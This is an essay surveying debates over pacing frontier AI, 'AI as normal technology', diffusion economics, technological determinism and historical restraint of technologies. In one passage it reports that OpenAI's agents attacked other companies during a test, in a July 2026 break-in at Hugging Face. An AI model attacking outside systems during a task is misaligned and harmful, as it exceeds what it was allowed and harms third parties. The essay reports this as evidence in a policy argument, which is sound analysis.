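A company can consistently want a rule that binds everyone while declining to follow it alone. But competition excuses only what it actually forces the company to do. Anthropic gave up six weeks of pretraining when it thought the safety work required it, so it can evidently tolerate some delay, and its current 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to impose on everyone. Amodei describes Anthropic's current wait as an experiment that may grow longer. Whether Anthropic lengthens it before a law requires it to will be better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

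Some critics think even the proposed law is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models after self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add only twelve weeks in total. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

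Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) reports. In September, Sanders, a socialist, appeared at a conference in Washington with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to call for strict limits on AI. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut it off from American AI.

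### Whether slower is faster

Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that accelerationists should support pacing for their own reasons, writing that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He is adapting a saying from military training, where a soldier who rushes to reload fumbles and takes longer than one who moves steadily. Applied to AI, it means that companies that hurry have accidents, then lose more time to repairs, investigations and public anger than they gained by hurrying.

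Whether that is true depends on how much time companies lose to accidents. A company that works at 80% of full speed all year makes as much progress as a full-speed company makes in 9.6 months. The faster company falls behind only if it loses more than 2.4 months a year to stoppages. OpenAI stopped training twice between July and September and had new models out by late November, so it may have lost close to that much time. Rao's claim is therefore plausible for a modest slowdown. But a company that halved its speed would make more progress than its full-speed rivals only if accidents stopped them for more than six months a year.

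An accident may also slow one company without slowing the technology. After several crashes, the authorities grounded de Havilland's Comet in 1954, but jets were carrying passengers across the Atlantic by 1958 and Boeing soon took the lead. Someone who only wanted jet travel to arrive soon had much less reason to regret de Havilland's haste than the company itself did.

An accident sometimes stops people who had no part in it. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan in 2011, the German government hurried to close its own reactors, although none had failed. An AI disaster could similarly help Sanders and Casar pass their ban. Suppose companies work at 80% speed for five years, which delays progress by a year, and suppose a disaster would lead to a ten-year ban. Pacing then prevents as much delay, on average, as it causes if it makes the disaster ten percentage points less likely. Accelerationists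 such as Andreessen, who think fears of catastrophe are overblown, don't believe the risk is that high to begin with.

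## The view that AI is an ordinary technology

Accelerationists and most people who want to slow AI down expect it to transform the world soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and have since extended it in a newsletter.

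"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't use "normal" to mean minor, and it predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI. It also argues that people can stay in control of AI without a technical breakthrough or drastic laws. The essay presents its view as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation. Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation, since slow change can also end badly.

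### From a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and people and firms then adopt the products. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising a firm. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses software as an example. The large language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and society may eventually adapt to software tailored to each person.

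Innovation is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero needed only hours to learn chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but the process took over two decades because companies had to keep each round of driving safe. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. A more capable AI might have spotted the mistake, but hospitals would still have good reason to test its work on real patients.

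The main precedent for slow diffusion is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity's productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged their buildings around the production line. They also had to hire and train workers differently, and nobody knew the best arrangement until many firms had experimented.

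### Why faster invention need not mean faster use

Suppose a technology takes two years to invent, three to turn into a reliable product and fifteen to spread. If AI cut the time for invention to zero, the whole process would still take eighteen years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. For the same reason, they don't think a new model's performance is evidence for or against their view.

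In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion": a company can now release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but people still take time to adopt it. Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Their original essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are too old to describe how people use AI now, but they show how far access can run ahead of changes in habits.

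Some delays have little to do with habits. Air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are well known. In law, AI may help both sides of a dispute write more without resolving the case any sooner.

The twenty-year example is weak where it assumes that the later stages stay the same length. A capable AI could help a firm reorganise itself, which an electric motor could not do. If the AI could read the same emails and use the same programs as an employee, the firm might not have to reorganise much. New firms could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their reply is convincing when the obstacle is a law that requires a doctor's signature, but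 less so when it is a manager who doesn't know how to use the software.

### What firms and programmers have gained so far

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, about 18% said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. But the survey counts a bakery that uses a chatbot for its advertisements the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department, so it measures how widely AI has spread, not how much work AI does.

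The consultancy McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries to an online survey that ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Of these respondents, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that 37% saw some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before. The previous report, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), put the share at 39%, so there is no sign of a rise on either figure. However, the share of firms that benefit can stay flat while the benefits grow, because a firm whose gains grew tenfold would give the same answer in both years.

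In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains through a single industry by studying more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a developer in the same year might have been using AI privately. They compared changes in the two developers' weekly output from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

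| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

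The study covers only public projects, and releases are so rare that most developers drop out of that comparison. Demirer and colleagues also couldn't measure quality directly. Still, a 30% rise in releases within months is large compared with the economy's usual growth in output per hour of about 2% a year. The gains also reached later stages of the work as the tools improved. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside a programmer raised them by 20%. All the tools in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have reduced the losses between stages. The results are good evidence that much of the gain is lost before it reaches users, but weaker evidence that the rest will take decades to arrive.

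### What intelligence can't supply

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a broader objection in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*. He is willing to assume that machines will become more intelligent than people in some respects, and he expects large productivity gains. But he doesn't think economies would grow explosively, because he doesn't believe a shortage of intelligence is what holds them back.

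Fukuyama argues that at 10% growth a year, China, America and Europe would soon run out of almost everything, because growth requires making things, and making things takes land, water and energy. An economy growing at that rate is about eleven times as large after 25 years. But economic growth measures value, and a better medicine can be worth far more than an old one without using more material. His objection has more force against forecasts in which growth consists mainly of new factories and machines.

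Designers also have to try things out, fail and adjust. Fukuyama says that no amount of superintelligence could ever simulate how material objects behave in the real world. This claim is too strong if it means that simulation can't replace any physical trials, since car makers already run many crash tests on computers. Better simulations reduce the number of prototypes, but engineers still have to build some.

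Fukuyama's best example is a talk in which an engineer at a leading AI company claimed that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, and that the obstacles are political. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the street torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who interferes. A richer economy could compensate the workers and shopkeepers, but that wouldn't persuade the gangs. Ordinary politics has blocked a cheap and familiar technology in these cities for decades, which counts against Nick Land's view that it can barely slow technology down.

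The McKinsey survey fits Fukuyama's distinction between software and material production. IDM reports that 12% of respondents were using AI agents at scale in information technology and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing.

### Safety at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's benefits and risks both arise when people use it, so governments needn't worry so much about how fast companies improve their models. They prefer safeguards around the model, such as audits before and during use, monitors that stop a system when it behaves unexpectedly, and limits that give it only the access a task requires. They add that carelessness is often bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo is ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where firms can leave others to bear the harm from accidents,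 as they once did in mining and meatpacking, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is awkward for this argument, because OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during a test. If Narayanan and Kapoor count the test as a use of AI, then the risk begins inside the laboratory, and decades of gradual diffusion would not delay it. Harmful uses can also spread faster than helpful ones. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without anyone's consent, but the hospital needs the agreement of its staff, patients and regulators before it relies on an AI system.

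### When AI does most of the research

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast, thanks to more computing power and more efficient models. AI contributes little at first because it starts from a small base, but at that rate its contribution soon becomes large.

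AI's contribution to research could be almost negligible and still overtake people's within two years if it grew fast enough. For example, if AI does 1% as much research as people do and its contribution grows 25-fold a year while human effort grows by 5%, AI will do about a quarter as much as people after one year and nearly six times as much after two. Total research effort will then be about seven times what it was at the start.

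This weakens the evidence from the surveys, since both sides would expect small effects in 2026. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's impact may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies.

Progress may not increase in proportion to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. If a drug needs four years of design and six years of trials, designing it instantly would still leave six years of trials. But AI can make trials more productive by choosing better candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If only half failed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although testing each one would take as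 long as before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow, but conclude that this makes the period dangerous. They imagine the last century's history happening ten times faster, with people still thinking at their normal speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led them to take a much riskier course. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to hold technology back, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much of it to arrive before institutions are ready. Both can be right about different technologies, since a new drug has to wait for a regulator and a new weapon may not.

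### Robots that build robots

Forecasts that the economy will grow by tens of percent a year rely on robots, because faster research alone would not produce that much growth. If a factory owner today doubles the number of machines without hiring anyone, output rises by much less than double, because the machines need people to run them. Robots that could do the workers' jobs would remove this limit. Factories could then make robots and more factories, and output could double each time the number of factories, machines and robots doubled.

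Economists can describe such an economy with one equation:

g = *s* × *A* − *d*

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate, *A* is the yearly output from a dollar's worth of robots and factories, *s* is the share of output that owners reinvest, and *d* is the share of equipment that wears out each year. If a dollar of equipment produces 50 cents of output, owners reinvest 60% of it and 10% of the equipment wears out, the economy grows by 20% a year and doubles in under four years. With the same reinvestment and wear, a dollar of output would raise growth to 50%. But if a dollar of equipment produces 33 cents, owners reinvest 20% and 5% wears out, growth is below 2%. Explosive growth therefore requires full automation, robots that pay for themselves quickly, and owners who spend much of the income on more robots.

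In *AI 2040*, a sequel to the scenario *AI 2027*, the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%, according to the economics newsletter issue *FP! Week In Review #41*. The newsletter's author thinks superintelligence could arrive soon but finds these growth figures impossible to take seriously. An economy that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years. Builders would have to find sites, ore and power connections for all that growth, and governments would have to keep granting permits while most people lost their jobs.

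The ultimate physical limits are much further away. The Earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Energy use growing by 50% a year would still exceed that supply within about 25 years. Long before then, growth would depend on whichever part robots couldn't make quickly. If robots could make everything except large electrical transformers, for example, new factories would have to wait for transformers.

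### Whether people remain necessary

The two sides make different assumptions about whether AI will replace people in every step of production or leave some steps that only people can do. Economists describe part of this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When the elasticity is below 1, adding more of one input brings limited gains unless the other input grows too.

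Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. From their model, the most that output can grow when AI supplies unlimited amounts of the automated input is:

maximum output ÷ original output = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

θ is the automated input's share in production, and σ is the elasticity, which must be below 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula matches an earlier result by the economist Charles Jones.

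| Share automated (θ) | Maximum output with σ = 0.25 | Maximum output with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

If people must still do even 1% of the work, unlimited AI multiplies output less than fivefold at the elasticity measured in software. That limit disappears if AI can do all of it. Demirer and colleagues warn that the software estimate may not apply to other industries. Better tools could also change both the elasticity and the share of work people must do.

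Narayanan and Kapoor expect the human share to persist because people move to new work as AI takes over the old. They predict more jobs will involve telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, and robots would have to do the same for manual workers. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, although they think obstacles outside the AI system would still prevent superintelligence. A clearer sign that they are wrong would be software releases rising almost as fast as lines of code, because that would mean people were no longer limiting what reaches users.

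Societies may also choose to keep some of the remaining work for humans. A law can require a person to approve a medicine or a building even when an AI could do it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power should lie outside the AI system. But a country that keeps such rules may face competition from one that drops them. Suppose a country with 5% of the world's output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After about 13 years, it would produce as much as all the others combined, provided they kept selling it the materials it needed.

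## Can a society refuse or redirect a technology?

A country that reserves some work for people may fall behind one that doesn't. Some writers draw a much broader conclusion, that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt to it, which historians call technological determinism. Nick Land's claim that capitalism and AI build themselves is one version, but most determinists argue from the history of invention and don't rely on his philosophy.

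Determinists often treat three claims as one. The first is that somebody will eventually invent a given technology. The second is that the invention will come at about a certain date whatever people do. The third and boldest is that what the technology will look like, who will use it and what for are also inevitable. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

### Technology that adds to itself

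*The Technological Society* (1954), by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, is a classic statement of determinism. By "technique", Ellul meant the rational methods organisations use to reach their goals as efficiently as they can, as *The Sociology of Technique* explains. Assembly lines, filing systems and advertising campaigns are all techniques. *Ellul and Technique* lists self-augmentation, the absence of limits and a tendency toward acceleration among the features he saw in technical progress.

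Ellul used the term "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows without anyone deciding that it should. Thousands of engineers each make a small improvement, and nobody chooses the combined result. People also use more technique to solve the problems that technique causes. When cars filled the streets, for example, cities put up traffic lights and built motorways. The motorways brought more cars and more exhaust, so engineers added catalytic converters. Unlike accelerationists, Ellul saw this growth as a loss of freedom.

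In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones, and that each success becomes a component for later combinations. Ten components can form 45 pairs and 20 can form 190, so doubling the components roughly quadruples the pairs. If inventors can combine two or more components at a time, 10 components give 1,013 combinations and 20 give more than a million.

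Nearly all of these combinations are useless, so we can't infer from their number how fast useful inventions appear. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy points to models in which the useful share shrinks while people get better at searching, which results in exponential growth, not acceleration.

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea in a computer experiment in 2006. They gave a program one simple logic gate and a list of useful functions, and the program combined parts at random. It kept any circuit that performed a listed function better than before and reused it as a part. It eventually built circuits that add eight-digit binary numbers, but not when the list omitted the simpler intermediate functions. Although the combinations were random, Arthur and Polak had decided which functions were useful. In an economy, customers, companies and governments decide that,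 so they still influence which combinations survive.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the system of interacting technologies the "technium". His essay *Progression of the Inevitable* offers three kinds of evidence that its general course is fixed. Trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, continue despite attempts to shift them. Peoples on separate continents developed technologies in much the same order. And most inventions had several independent inventors. Moore's law is a poor example, because chip companies spent years following shared roadmaps designed to keep it going. Simultaneous invention is better evidence.

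### What simultaneous invention shows

On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that several people normally make the same discovery independently, and that it is discoveries made only once that need explaining.

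In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton called discoveries "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Determinists tend to omit this condition. Governments and companies influence how much attention a problem gets whenever they fund or forbid research.

A list of duplicates also doesn't show how many inventions had no duplicate. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to count both. In structural biology, where teams record their results in a shared database before publishing, more than one team independently found the structure of about 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that someone else reached the result first in about 2.5% of research projects. Disputes over who invented something first affected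 only about 0.02% of American patent applications.

Kelly relies on surveys in which most scientists say that somebody has beaten them to a result, but these surveys are consistent with the low measured rates. A scientist with a 2.5% chance of being beaten on each project has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once in 40 projects, so it can happen to most scientists even though few discoveries have two discoverers. Kelly adds that many duplicates go unrecorded because researchers drop a project when they see others working on it. This is probably true, and it makes the measured rates somewhat too low.

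Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer gave up. The answer depends on the chance that somebody else makes the discovery in a given year, which is constant in the table.

| Yearly chance | Discovered within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 78% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |

Clancy thinks a rate like 10% is plausible for important ideas, because people can often see their value in advance. In structural biology, the most promising proteins attract many times as many teams as typical ones. He concludes that the main body of human knowledge would have developed in much the same way, but its finer details could easily have been different. So the claim that somebody will eventually invent a technology is well supported when many people can see its value, as they clearly can with AI.

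The claim about timing is much weaker. (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Delays of ten or twenty years matter a great deal in a dispute about whether society has time to prepare for AI, even though they hardly affect a theory about the whole course of civilization.

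Kelly concedes that the form a technology takes isn't inevitable. During the Second World War, six teams of nuclear scientists in four countries separately worked out the same formula for a chain reaction, though they weren't entirely independent because they had all started from the same pre-war physics. Four teams treated the formula only as theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of those teams went on to build the bomb. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable but the particular way it was put to use wasn't, and that such particulars often matter more to people than the inevitable part.

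### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues apply determinism to the future of work in their essay for Mechanize. They describe technology as a tree that people discover rather than design, since nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained it only two years later. They also point to the Aztecs, whose civilization had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years, yet had irrigation, street grids, currency and a bureaucracy when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519.

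People in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, but they didn't use wheels for transport, partly because they had no large animals to pull carts. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly therefore distinguishes between a technology that will inevitably be invented and one that will inevitably be widely used. He argues that somebody will eventually build almost anything that can be built, but that few inventions come into wide use. The picture phone, for example, existed for decades before many people wanted one.

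Barnett and colleagues predict that companies will automate virtually every human job. Simultaneous invention can't establish that a technology will be used so widely. For that, they rely on competition. They argue that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a company could send a thousand robots into a thousand rooms without any workers. In their view, companies and countries that automate fully will then outgrow the rest.

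Competition pushes countries to adopt new technology, but laws affect which ways of working can compete. In the 1830s, British mill owners warned that limits on child labour would hand their trade to foreigners. Parliament passed the limits anyway, and Britain remained the world's leading textile exporter for decades. Full automation might give a country a much larger advantage than child labour did, which would make laws limiting it harder to keep. The size of that advantage is an economic question that can't be answered from the history of invention.

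Barnett and colleagues also reply to two familiar examples of restraint. They say countries could forgo nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams were good substitutes, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think countries can't forgo a technology with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable benefits. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which several states built despite efforts to stop them. They also mention American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet.

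Their rule is reasonable but hard to test, because people tend to judge a technology's advantages after they know what happened. If every country had given up a weapon, historians could find reasons why it had never been worth much. Their rule also fits nuclear weapons less neatly than they suggest. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them. Treaties and political pressure came too late to prevent the invention, but they helped limit which countries have the weapons.

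### Dependence that looks like autonomy

The political theorist Langdon Winner explains in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) why technology can seem to run itself. A car is useless without fuel, repair shops, highways and factories. Once people choose the car as their means of travel, they have to supply what Winner calls "the entire set of means to the means". Each of these requires other things in turn, so a society can end up making enormous investments that it never chose and might have wanted to avoid.

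These demands are conditional on an earlier choice. People need highways because they chose cars, even if nobody understood at the time how much that choice would involve. Winner compares the choice to having a child, which also commits parents to a long series of further actions. Someone who looks only at the later demands will think the technology controls what people do.

Winner also blames a habit of not asking where a technology will lead. People expect inventions to have welcome side effects that nobody planned, so they treat attempts to decide the outcome in advance as hostile to progress. He complains that social scientists didn't seriously ask how television affects children until it had been around for almost thirty years. He calls this "voluntary determinism", meaning that the process is partly out of control because people have agreed to let it continue.

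People can even change their goals to suit their machines. Winner calls this "reverse adaptation", as Mars Hill Audio explains. For example, a school that buys software to mark multiple-choice tests may start to teach whatever such tests can measure.

If Winner is right, societies have the most freedom early on, when they know least about what they are choosing. American cities could have limited cars with fairly little disruption in 1910. By 1960, limits would have been far more disruptive because people had bought houses that they could reach only by car. Similarly, a hospital that tries an AI system alongside its staff can easily stop using it, but stopping becomes hard once the hospital has dismissed them.

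### Who settles the form

In *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker treat a technology's design as the outcome of disagreements between social groups. Different groups can understand the same object differently, which they call "interpretative flexibility". A disagreement reaches "closure" when the groups consider the problem solved and one design becomes standard.

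*The Social Construction*, a set of university notes from UMSL, summarises the example of the air-filled bicycle tyre. John Dunlop thought the tyre was the best solution to vibration. Few people liked it at first, since it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sport cyclists didn't care about vibration. But it was also faster, which won over important groups of cyclists. The tyre became standard because of its speed, although that wasn't why Dunlop had recommended it.

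Physics still mattered, because the tyre was faster and the cyclists' decision to value speed didn't make it so. The example therefore shows that people influence a technology's form within physical limits, which is a weaker conclusion than some social constructionists would draw.

Accidents of timing also matter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), an article on the standard typewriter keyboard, Paul David calls a sequence of economic changes "path-dependent" when remote events, including chance ones, can strongly affect the outcome. Nuclear reactors are an example. According to Athenarium's *Bandwagon jumping*, the US Navy's first nuclear submarine used a reactor cooled by pressurized water. When demand for civilian reactors arose, most buyers and sellers were ready for that design, while a gas-cooled alternative was at least twelve years away. Household refrigerators might also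 have run on gas. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) attributes the success of electric models to the power industry's influence over consumers.

After weighing both sides, Clancy expects major kinds of technology to appear eventually in some form, but he thinks government policy can greatly affect their timing, order and details. That seems to be the best reading of the evidence.

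### Technologies that people have held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including geoengineering, gene drives and much medical research. The list also includes genetically modified crops and fracking, which are now common in the United States, so it is better evidence of delay than of refusal. But she rejects the assumption that a delay is worthless unless it lasts forever.

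The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over American land in 1973. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. The ban was easy to enforce, because everyone below can hear a sonic boom and an airliner needs permission to land. Concorde also used a lot of fuel, and ordinary jets were a cheap substitute. The American ban lasted half a century before President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025.

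President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international convention banned such weapons in 1972. The United States gave up little, because germs are slow and unpredictable weapons and it already had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. The convention had no inspection system, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

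**Human germline editing** means changing an embryo's genes so that the child can pass on the changes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. One scientist with widely available tools was therefore enough to defeat a ban on doing it at all. But hardly anyone has followed him. Doctors depend on their licences and reputations, and parents who fear an inherited disease can usually screen embryos instead. Grace notes that many countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though editing might make them more competitive.

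American utilities cancelled many planned nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as costs rose, safety rules tightened and the accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. France kept building them and came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Two rich countries made very different use of the same technology, which is hard to explain if technology follows its own course whatever societies choose.

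In 1974, biologists agreed to pause some gene-splicing experiments, which combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and resumed work under safety rules that prohibited certain experiments. The pause held partly because few laboratories could do the work and most of them depended on public grants. The short pause changed how biologists worked but did not stop the technology.

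Holding a technology back isn't necessarily wise. Countries that avoided nuclear power burned more coal, and the air pollution from coal kills people. Grace mentions that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases are evidence against the claim that technologies are inevitable, but they don't show that a slower pace is better.

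### How AI compares

The equipment for training frontier AI is unusually easy to control. Training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power companies can find them. Training frontier AI resembles enriching uranium for nuclear weapons in that both need rare equipment housed in large facilities.

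Like encryption software, a finished model is a set of files. A thief can copy them in hours, and a developer who publishes them can't take them back. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Governments therefore have much more control before a model spreads than afterwards.

Better training methods weaken control over chips too. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and governments limit every training run to 10,000. If researchers cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, the model fits under the limit after just over two years. From then on, governments would have to cut the limit to a third every year to keep the model out of reach, and within ten years two chips would be enough to train it. Such rapid savings may not last that long, but a limit on chips is still better suited to delaying a capability than to banning it permanently.

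AI also has most of the features that Barnett and colleagues associate with failed attempts to restrain a technology. Its benefits could be quick and large, it has military uses, and many companies and governments already want it. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, their rivals carried on.

Grace replies that the incentive depends on what people believe about the danger. Nobody has an economic reason to build a machine that they expect to kill them. If AI developers expected superintelligence to do so, they could refrain from building it even without a treaty. However, they would nearly all have to agree. If each of 20 capable developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a lethal design to be safe, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 88%. Grace allows that developers might persist in such a mistake, in which case somebody would have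 to stop them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious efforts to slow the technology but argues that researchers should also keep trying to make it safe, which is sensible when restraint might fail.

A permanent worldwide ban on a particular AI capability would be very hard to keep. Delaying the largest training runs would be more feasible, because there are few sites to inspect. Governments have the most control over the form AI takes, since they can decide who is liable for an AI system's mistakes, which decisions need a person's approval, and whether developers may publish their most dangerous models.

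The belief that AI is inevitable affects these choices. MIT Technology Review warned in 1998 that technological trends will probably become inescapable if everyone thinks they are. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. German officials had given up on a wartime bomb in 1942, but the Americans didn't learn this until late 1944, when their own project was far advanced. American and Chinese officials could make the same mistake about AI if neither side can see what the other is building. Inspectors who count chips would help enforce a limit and could also show each government whether the race it fears is happening.

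## Has technical progress sped up over the long run?

Governments have less time to agree on limits to AI if technology in general is changing faster and faster. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks it is, and he traces the speed-up back to the first living cells. The historical record partly supports him. Population and output grew faster and faster for thousands of years, but that pattern broke down in the past century.

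### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to advance faster. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money into improving it. When a method such as shrinking transistors reaches its limits, Kurzweil expects a new one to take over.

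He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. Measured at the 2001 rate, he wrote, the next 25 years would bring a century of progress, and the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of it. Those figures fit a calculation that applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the first century of progress takes 30 years, and the total is about 15,000 years. Nobody can check either total, because there is no agreed way to measure "a year of progress".

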